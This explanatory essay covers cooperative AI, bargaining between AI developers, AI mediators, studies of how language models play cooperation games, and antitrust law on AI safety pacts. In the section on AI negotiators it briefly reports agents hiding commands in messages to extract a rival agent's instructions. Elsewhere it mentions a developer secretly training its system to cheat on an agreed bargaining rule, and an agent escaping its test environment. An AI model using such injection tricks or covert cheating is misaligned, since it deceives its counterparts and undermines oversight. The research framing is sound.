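Developers could hand some of their bargaining to AI systems, which may be able to make kinds of agreement that people can't. Cooperative AI is the field that studies this. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defined it as AI research that tries to help "individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". Dafoe and colleagues think cooperation depends on understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments they can rely on, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. The paper led to a $15 million foundation for cooperative AI research, according to GovAI's web summary of the same title.

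Two other works set much of the field's agenda. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) examines how powerful AI systems, or people who rely on them, could end up in destructive conflicts. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposes extending game theory to players that are computer programs, which others can copy, read and simulate.

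The field matters to AI developers for two reasons. AI might help people agree, for instance by mediating between two companies. Developers may also have to agree with one another before they deploy their systems, because the systems could clash even if each works as intended.

### Why aligned systems can still clash

An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers want. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two almost perfectly aligned systems produce a terrible result. Two agents each supply half of a service and choose the quality of that half, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus 4 if its own half is the worse one or plus 2 if the halves are equal.

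If both agents choose a quality of 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is a quality of 0, where each agent gets 2, even though both care mainly about providing a good service.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk applies this worry to bargaining. Torges points out that the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to one over Cuba in 1962. More intelligent leaders would not necessarily have avoided the danger. Two very capable negotiators can fail to agree because they use different rules for deciding what is fair, and intelligence does not single out one rule as correct.

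In the earlier example of an agreement worth 100, Nash's rule gave the leader 60. If the leader's AI system insists on 60 and the follower's insists on an equal split of 50, their demands total 110 and the developers end up racing, even though each system is applying a reasonable rule.

AI systems may also start with different beliefs about each other. If one makes a serious threat and the other thinks it is bluffing, the conflict can escalate. Torges thinks such differences could last, because a system has little evidence of how a rival would act in a situation that has never arisen.

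Both problems are more likely when developers work separately. Systems that train together learn to reach agreements because failing to agree lowers their reward, but they may not be able to do so with systems they did not train with. Torges compares this to cultural differences in the ultimatum game. Western students' average offer to the other player is usually 42 to 48 per cent of the money, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Torges concedes that there is only weak evidence that such differences make people from different cultures cooperate less with each other.

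Torges argues that any rule for dividing gains favours someone, so choosing the rule is itself a bargaining problem. This is an objection to leaving the problem to future AI systems, even though they should be better at solving problems than people are. Today's developers are better placed to agree on a rule because they don't yet know which one would favour them. The students who read a lawsuit before learning which side they were on settled more often for the same reason. This advantage shrinks as the companies' positions become clearer, since a developer that expects to stay ahead can already guess that it will prefer a rule that rewards strength.

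### One joint system or several compatible ones

Torges considers two solutions. Developers could build separate systems that are compatible, meaning their bargaining doesn't end in disaster. To do this, the developers might agree on a common principle for dividing gains, a procedure for settling serious disputes, or the instructions they give to people who rate a system's bargaining during training. Alternatively, they could build one system together, so there would be no second system to bargain with.

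Suppose developers A and B get 3 and 2 respectively if both adopt A's rule, 2 and 3 if both adopt B's, and nothing if they adopt different rules. Once they agree, neither gains by leaving, so the agreement needs little enforcement. If one developer is clearly ahead and commits first, the other does best to follow. If neither is ahead, each may hold out for its own rule. A developer that refuses its rival's rule loses 2 in that round, but gains 1 in every later round if the rival then gives in.

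Torges would prefer a joint system, which would also end the race between the developers who took part, but suspects that most developers would choose compatible systems. Merging two organisations is expensive and difficult, and Torges knows of no case in which rivals did so to solve a coordination problem. Joint projects such as the CERN physics laboratory mostly arose because members wanted to share costs or expertise.

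The claim that compatible systems need little enforcement seems too optimistic. A developer could publicly adopt the common rule but secretly train its system to demand slightly more. If the other system usually gives way, the developer gains by cheating, and both developers face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Torges suggests tournaments in which systems from different laboratories bargain with each other before release, which might reveal this kind of cheating as well as unintended incompatibilities. Musk's proposal that laboratories test one another's models could include such tournaments. But a rule that every new system must work well with existing ones would give an advantage to whoever deployed first, because later developers would have to adapt.

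### Programs that can read each other

People can promise to cooperate if others do, but nobody can look inside their heads to check. A program can make its choice depend on the text of another program. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 5 if it races alone. Now suppose each developer submits a program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. Both submit this one:

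*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race.*

The programs match, so both hold back and each developer gets 3. If one developer submits anything else, the other's program races, and the developer that switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so game theorists call this a program equilibrium. The developers cooperate in a single round, without a court or future retaliation.

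This version is fragile because one extra space in the code would make the programs race. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program that holds back 1 per cent of the time without looking at its rival. Otherwise it simulates the rival's program playing against it and copies the rival's choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every level has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain. After about 100 levels on average, one simulated program holds back, and every program above it copies that choice. A developer whose program always raced would get 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 against this one, much less than 3.

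Programs can also give up options in stages. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe "disarmament games", in which players take turns removing some of their own possible moves, each waiting for proof that the other has done so. This resembles Osgood's small steps, but a company may be able to prove that it has deleted an option from a program more easily than a government can prove that it has destroyed a weapon.

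Two developers could apply conditional code to the 60-day waiting period that Amodei proposed. Each would install a short program that blocks its capability researchers from accessing a new model as long as the rival runs the same program. If the rival removed its copy, the researchers would regain access, so neither company would have to wait alone for long.

All of this depends on strong assumptions about transparency. Each side has to see the other's real program and know that nobody can swap it later. The program also has to control what actually happens. In Clifton's example, two robots choose by pressing buttons, and reading a robot's code doesn't prove that it will press the button the code selects. A company could likewise run the agreed lock on one set of computers and keep a copy of the model on another.

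Most of a language model's behavior depends on its billions of weights, and nobody can yet inspect these to predict how it will bargain. Showing the weights to a rival would also let the rival copy the model. Conditional code is therefore more realistic for a short, readable program that controls access to a model than for the model itself.

Improving AI systems' ability to make binding commitments is also dangerous, because a system that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Clifton compares this to a game of chicken in which each driver wants to be the first to throw away the steering wheel. Transparency can prevent a crash by revealing that the other driver is about to do this, but it can also encourage drivers to try it, since it works only if the other driver sees it.

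### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Developers who can't agree on how their systems should bargain could still agree on what happens if the bargaining fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. They call it "safe" if this is true no matter how the systems would have played the original game.

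Suppose two developers' AI agents bargain over a supply of chips. If one agent insists and the other concedes, their developers get 4 and 1 respectively. If both concede, each developer gets 3. If both insist, the dispute ends in sabotage and each developer loses 10. The developers agree to replace the sabotage with a month in which neither uses the chips, so each loses only 1. They also instruct their agents to bargain exactly as if each developer would still lose 10. The agents then insist and concede in the same cases as before, so the change can't leave either developer worse off, and each loses 9 less whenever both agents insist.

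The difficulty is making sure the agents follow this instruction. An agent that counts a clash as a loss of 10 should insist only if it thinks the chance of the other insisting is below 1 in 12, whereas one that counts the true loss of 1 should insist whenever that chance is below 1 in 3. A developer could gain by secretly letting its agent use the true loss, and if both did so, the agents might clash much more often. Each developer therefore needs some way to check how the other's agent makes decisions, as in a program equilibrium.

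Clifton discusses a related defence against extortion, called a surrogate goal. An AI system adopts an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about and treats threats against it as seriously as threats against the owner's real interests. A blackmailer who finds the extra goal slightly easier to threaten will choose it, and carrying out the threat then harms nothing the owner values. This works only if the blackmailer believes the system will respond to such threats.

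Clifton points out that two states could also avoid a war by letting one simulated battle decide who gets the prize, if both trusted the simulator. In the earlier war example, this would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B on average, 10 more to each than fighting. As with drawing lots, the loser might still fight, except perhaps where software controls the prize and can hand it over automatically.

### AI as a mediator between people

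*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, reports the best-known test of an AI mediator. The mediator is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticise the statement with the broadest predicted support, and the system revises it.

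More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The human mediators were other participants, whom the researchers paid extra for good statements, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator.

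Later researchers tried AI mediation in harder cases. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human annotators on 50 written disputes. Judges who didn't know which was which rated the models' messages as good as or better than the humans' in 84 per cent of cases, but the disputes were texts that nobody had a stake in. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 process with about 138 participants that produced joint statements supported by at least 84 per cent of each side, though these participants already worked for peace.

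Developers have a different problem from most of these participants. They have already found wording that many of them can sign, as in the Paris call, but deciding who gives up what is harder. A mediator that looks for the statement with the broadest support may choose one so vague that it requires nobody to give anything up.

A mediator could be more useful if each company confidentially told it the worst terms the company would accept, and the mediator revealed only whether a deal was possible. But a company would still have a reason to claim that it needed better terms than it did. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it isn't certain in advance that a trade would benefit both, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. This applies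 to both AI and human mediators.

An AI mediator could do better if it checked evidence instead of relying on what the companies told it. It might test both companies' unreleased models inside a sealed computer, report only whether they were within an agreed distance of each other, and then erase everything else, including trade secrets that a human inspector would remember. But both companies would have to trust the sealed computer, and engineers have not yet fully tested the hardware this would need.

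Another obstacle is that Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and the strongest language models all belong to companies that might be parties to a pacing agreement. People think less of a proposal when it comes from a rival, and Google has little reason to accept terms drafted by Anthropic's Claude. The parties might do better with an openly available model that none of them made, even a less capable one, because each could run it and check that it gave the same answers.

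### AI as a negotiator for one side

A negotiating agent tries to get good terms for its owner. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, reached more deals and did better overall. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share, but they tended to have longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

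Some agents used tricks that human negotiators can't, such as hiding commands in their messages to make the other agent reveal its instructions or change its behaviour. A developer would be reckless to give its real bargaining limits to an agent that is vulnerable to these tricks.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that buy and sell for consumers. Weaker models got worse deals, and some agents spent more than their budget. If the same happens when AI developers use agents to negotiate with each other, the company with the best model would have an additional advantage. Its rivals would probably insist on human negotiators or on using the same model for both sides.

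### How language models play cooperation games

Researchers have also begun to test whether language models cooperate in situations like those developers face. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a collection of AI risks to create 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of a classic two-player game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. They had 15 models each play both sides. The models chose the option with the best total payoff for the two players 61 per cent of the time.

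| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Results differed more between models than between games, and more capable models didn't consistently do better. A model can score high and still be a poor negotiator, because one that always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma is easy to exploit. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results fell by six points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

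The models' behaviour also depended heavily on presentation. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91 per cent of the time. In simple coordination games, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 points. A developer asking a model for advice on a slowdown could therefore get opposite answers depending on whether it described the situation in words or numbers.

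Cobben and colleagues then added text to the scenarios describing arrangements that might help. When the text described a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player, the average for six models rose from 62 to 93 per cent. The mediator existed only as text in the instructions, so this result shows that the models follow such recommendations, not that AI can mediate between companies. Some arrangements backfired in chicken. Mutual crashes rose from 6 to 26 per cent when models read that the players had exchanged messages, and to 38 per cent with contracts. Trust is dangerous in chicken because a player who expects the other to yield may drive straight on, as the models often did when told that the other side would yield.

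A weakness of the benchmark is that GPT-5.1 both wrote the scenarios and judged which ones were good enough to keep. Two people checked a sample of 30 scenarios and usually agreed about which game each represented. Most of the 15 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Language models in the AI race game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race game that two of the team, Fernández Domingos and Han, had run with human volunteers. The rules were the same, including the choice between Safe and Unsafe development and the three levels of maximum risk. They compared 60 players from each of seven models with 340 people over the first five rounds. They also examined which facts about the race best predicted a player's next move.

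| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk level |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Risk level for two, rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but its sequences of moves differ from people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the players into 11 groups by these sequences, and people appeared in all 11. More than half of the GPT-5.4-nano players fitted no group, and all the Claude Opus 5 players fell into two groups. Running one model 60 times is therefore more like testing one person repeatedly than testing 60 people.

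Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, whereas the human volunteers played Unsafe as often at 90 per cent as at 60. A policymaker who tested a liability rule on the model could wrongly conclude that a large enough penalty eliminates carelessness.

Models also respond far too strongly to descriptions of their assigned role. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive disliked risk and others that the executive loved it. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas the volunteers' own taste for gambling had hardly affected their play. A researcher who simulates a "cautious" and a "reckless" chief executive this way learns mostly how models interpret those words.

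A model may not understand the game it is playing. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't among the seven compared. Its moves looked plausible, and it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues report no such test for the other seven models, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game.

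Experienced decision makers are no easier for language models to imitate. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and when they simulated a team's discussion, its members agreed far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, unlike in the race game. There is no reason to expect a simulated board to argue as a real one would about delaying a model worth billions of dollars.

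Developers can still use models to prepare for negotiations in ways that don't depend on the models behaving like people. They could give a draft pacing agreement to many AI agents and ask each to find a way to race without technically breaking it. Lawyers and engineers could then check every loophole the agents found. A real loophole needs closing even if a human executive would never have thought of it.

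## Competition law and cooperation that does harm

A joint promise to wait 60 days before using a new model could reduce risk, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to delay a better product. Like such a promise, a cartel depends on communication, monitoring and the threat of retaliation. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists partly to stop rivals from using these tools against their customers.

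### One game, two kinds of agreement

In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, each firm gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 5 if it races alone. Suppose two firms play it every quarter and agree to hold back, and each threatens to race forever if the other breaks the agreement. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff next quarter, so patient firms have a higher δ. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 5 once and 1 in every later quarter, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The agreement is therefore stable if δ is at least 0.5. If the rival needs two quarters to notice a breach, the firm that cheats gets 5 twice, and δ must be at least 0.71.

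This calculation is the same whether the firms hold back by testing their models for longer or by selling less computing time to keep its price high.

| | Safety agreement | Output cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest stable δ, breach noticed after one quarter | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest stable δ, breach noticed after two quarters | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Effect on everyone else, per quarter (illustrative) | Gain of 10 from lower risk | Loss of 10 from higher prices |

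The last row does not affect the others, because the firms neither receive the gain nor bear the loss. A judge also could not tell from the firms' profits which kind of agreement they had made, because both kinds last only if they are more profitable for the firms than competing. A single agreement can also be of both kinds, since a company that delays a safer model can keep charging for the old one.

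Openness about prices can help sellers. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) describes how the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms charged for concrete in 1993, hoping to encourage competition. Within a year, average prices had risen by 15 to 20 per cent. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard thought the most likely reason was that each firm could now see when another undercut it.

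### What American law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts read as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those that fix prices or limit output with no other purpose, are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court doesn't ask what effect they had. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight describe this distinction as decisive for a pacing agreement. They contrast a joint slowdown, which could count as a limit on output, with an agreement to invest in safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

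Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers would do better to argue that customers can't judge a model's safety for themselves, so a common standard improves the product and lets honest sellers compete on safety. This argument works for a testing standard but is harder to extend to a limit on how fast everyone may improve.

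A company that slows down alone breaks no antitrust law, but asking competitors to join in can be legally risky even if none accepts. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused U-Haul, a truck rental company, of inviting its rival Budget to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. U-Haul settled. Osgood's method, in which one side announces a concession and invites a response, looks similar to such an invitation when the parties sell competing products.

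The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint work. Congress passed it in 1984 for research and extended it to production in 1993. It covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, which courts must judge under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of their agreement, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only the actual loss instead of the usual three times as much. But with narrow exceptions, the act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' marketing or their other research, as a pacing agreement does. A 2004 amendment added organisations that set standards through open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal. The amendment doesn't protect the companies that take part in these organisations, so the founders of the planned AI standards body would not be covered.

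In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to the legal site Mondaq, this covered technical information, such as attack signatures and ways to defend against attacks, but not prices, output, customers, costs or business plans. The next year Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law, initially for ten years. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement is a useful model for reports of AI vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents, but it probably doesn't settle any questions about pace or release dates.

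Applied to the developers' plans, these rules give roughly the following order, from safest to riskiest.

| What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Tell each other how an agent escaped its test environment | Low |
| Build a common safety test | Low if others can use it too |
| Require the same test result before any release | Moderate, because it can delay products and exclude rivals |
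| Exchange release dates or unreleased models' capabilities | High |
| Agree on a joint delay or a capability limit | Highest, possibly illegal *per se* |

Using an intermediary doesn't necessarily remove the antitrust risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software that used their unpublished data. An evaluator such as METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, creates less legal risk if it publishes its findings about each company's safeguards than if it passes one company's plans to the other.

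### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, which other reports call xAI). Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction, a jury trial and triple damages. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they hope to represent all paying US subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, and argue that a slowdown makes those subscriptions less valuable.

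The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, and the support that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed the same day as acceptance. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Since Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a waiver, the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

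They also claim that the coordination began in July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* links this claim to a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which it says the laboratories signed. If the statement was the employees' open letter of that month, it is weaker evidence of coordination than one signed by the laboratories, because the letter didn't bind the employers.

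The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies govern its safety. The plaintiffs argue that competitors aren't allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement and that it hurt them. People can praise an essay without accepting a limit. Musk said at the time that research was unlikely to slow, and Anthropic released two models in November. They may also struggle to show what they would otherwise have received. Legal 500 reports that a federal judge in another case dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would have been available.

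Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, noted in early October that no court had certified the class. Legal 500 described the case on 8 November without mentioning any ruling. Whatever its outcome, the suit has already made it legally riskier for developers to talk to each other. A public declaration that creates common knowledge among rivals also gives a plaintiff dated evidence of who said what.

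### Who wants a waiver

In his essay, Amodei suggested that the government could mediate between laboratories or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. By October, some companies seem to have wanted more than a narrow waiver. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

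Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that leading companies might want safety rules to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general then running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was friendlier. He thought existing law left enough room for work on safety, but promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.

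Two of their predecessors under President Biden agree that no exemption is needed. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, says the law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, points out that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

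These critics are right about the first rows of the table above, but Kanter's answer doesn't cover the last row, which contains the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody in this debate has shown that five companies could lawfully agree on a speed limit today. Some critics see that as a good reason to keep the law as it is, but this differs from arguing that the companies can already do what they want.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed unnamed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but favoured official guidance. One warned that balancing lost competition against safety might conflict with the engineers' case and would invite companies to cite every other worthy cause. Another preferred ordinary regulation, saying the big developers had shown that they lack the right incentives.

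By early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor the Federal Trade Commission appeared to have issued guidance on joint safety work by rivals. In December 2024 they had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were revising those guidelines. The Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety in September. It published AI guidance on 3 December, which STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes as advice to prosecutors on judging how businesses control their own AI systems.

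Companies can meanwhile ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July, then on 5 August withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs either, and the subscribers sued without waiting for any agency.

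Two other routes offer firmer protection. Competitors may jointly lobby Congress for a law, even one that would restrict competition, so Amodei's turn to legislation in November also lowered his legal risk. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Such an agreement would match Amodei's narrow waiver fairly closely, but a president who rejects a slowdown is unlikely to sponsor it.

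### The European rules

An American waiver wouldn't protect a developer in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Companies can break this rule without signing anything. In cases about pricing software, officials have stressed that concerted conduct or an exchange of information is enough, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

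In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The carmakers had been free to discuss many technical questions, but they also agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could collude in the same way over a safety standard if each assured the others that it wouldn't exceed the minimum.

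The treaty allows some restrictive agreements. The companies have to show that their agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that real competition remains. A shared test could meet these conditions, but it would be harder to show that a slowdown gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, because most of the people it protects from a catastrophe aren't the developers' customers.

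### Rules that shut out smaller developers

A joint rule can harm competition even if the companies that wrote it keep competing with each other. Suppose it requires audits and security that cost $20 million a year. A company with annual sales of $50 billion would hardly notice the expense, but one with sales of $40 million would have to spend half its revenue on it.

One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes, who said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal. It failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the steel-pipe makers. The worry about fumes may have been sincere, but people with a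 financial interest decided the question.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion blog, makes this accusation about the White House accord. The accord's four layers of control resemble what the largest laboratories already have, and its signatories agreed that these measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress codified them, smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have to build the same structures from scratch.

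The leading companies have a commercial motive for wanting a 60-day wait to apply to everyone. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many open-weight models come from China and cost less to use. If only the leaders had to wait, followers could close up to half of that gap during the 60 days. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' safety fears are genuine but that their commercial interests also matter.

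A rule isn't wrong just because its supporters stand to gain from it. A developer can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, so stricter tests before an open release may be justified. The better safeguard is to apply rules according to the model's capability and the developer's size. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on developers that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies, though not a small developer whose model is as dangerous as a large one's.

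### Cooperation that speeds up the danger

Cooperation between developers can also do harm. If two laboratories share computing power and discoveries, both may reach a dangerous system sooner. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (June 2026) proposes allowing this sharing but charging the laboratories for the danger it creates. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who recommended taxing an activity by the harm it does to others.

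Kapelko builds on Tan's model, in which players deploy AGI first even when they expect to lose by doing so. The value of a laboratory's AI project grows at an average rate μ, and the laboratory deploys once this value reaches a threshold. The chance that deployment is safe is 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses. A matchmaker pairs laboratories that could use each other's computers, data or designs. A deal multiplies the pair's combined value by *k*, so they reach the threshold sooner and have less time for safety research.

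For two equal laboratories, each deploys about (*k* − 1)/μ earlier. Kapelko adds the two together, multiplies by the safety lost per unit of time and by the damage from a disaster, *D*, and sets the fee at

*r* = λ exp(−λτ) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/μ.

The matchmaker spends the fees on alignment research, which raises λ. Kapelko proves that, with enough deals, research catches up and the range in which players deploy at an expected loss disappears.

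Suppose a deal makes both projects 5 per cent more valuable, their value grows at 50 per cent a year, λ is 0.5 a year and the laboratories would otherwise have spent two years on safety. Each laboratory then deploys about five weeks earlier. The formula gives an added risk of disaster of 3.7 percentage points and a fee of 3.7 per cent of *D*.

Kapelko assumes that the gain from a deal comfortably exceeds any reasonable fee, but the formulas contradict this when a disaster would be very large. The laboratories gain (*k* − 1) times their combined value, and the fee is also proportional to (*k* − 1), so *k* doesn't affect whether they sign. They will sign only if their average value is above λ exp(−λτ)*D*/μ, which in the example is 37 per cent of *D*, the cost of a disaster. Two laboratories worth $1.3 trillion each, Anthropic's valuation when it went public, would sign only if a disaster cost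 less than about $3.5 trillion. If it cost a year of world output, about $120 trillion, they would gain $130 billion from the deal and have to pay a fee of $4.4 trillion.

By Pigou's logic, the laboratories should refuse such a deal because it does more harm than good. But then the matchmaker collects no fee, and alignment research gets no money. A fee low enough to attract the laboratories would no longer cover the harm. The scheme can both charge for the full harm and fund alignment research only if the potential disaster is modest compared with the companies' own value.

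The fee also has to cost laboratories less than arranging a deal themselves. Kapelko argues that direct deals are rare and costly because the parties have to find matching assets, divide the rights and check compliance. Yet in October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. The matchmaker would deter direct deals by excluding the laboratories that made them. Kapelko shows that this works if the parties are patient and expect many more deals, but an American court might treat the exclusion as a boycott.

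The most useful part of the paper concerns research that makes models both safer and more capable. Training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, also made ChatGPT a commercial success. Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded work has this effect, safety never overtakes capabilities, however many deals are made. In a stricter version of the model, even a small spillover into capabilities makes a very large programme counterproductive. The limit on spillover is tightest when much safety work remains and deployment is near. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, but concedes that researchers have no settled way to judge this for some important work. The warning applies equally to the shared safety research that Askell and colleagues recommended, which involves no fee.

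### Telling safety cooperation from collusion

Lawyers, officials and researchers have proposed several features that make cooperation less likely to harm outsiders.

| Feature | Who proposed it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
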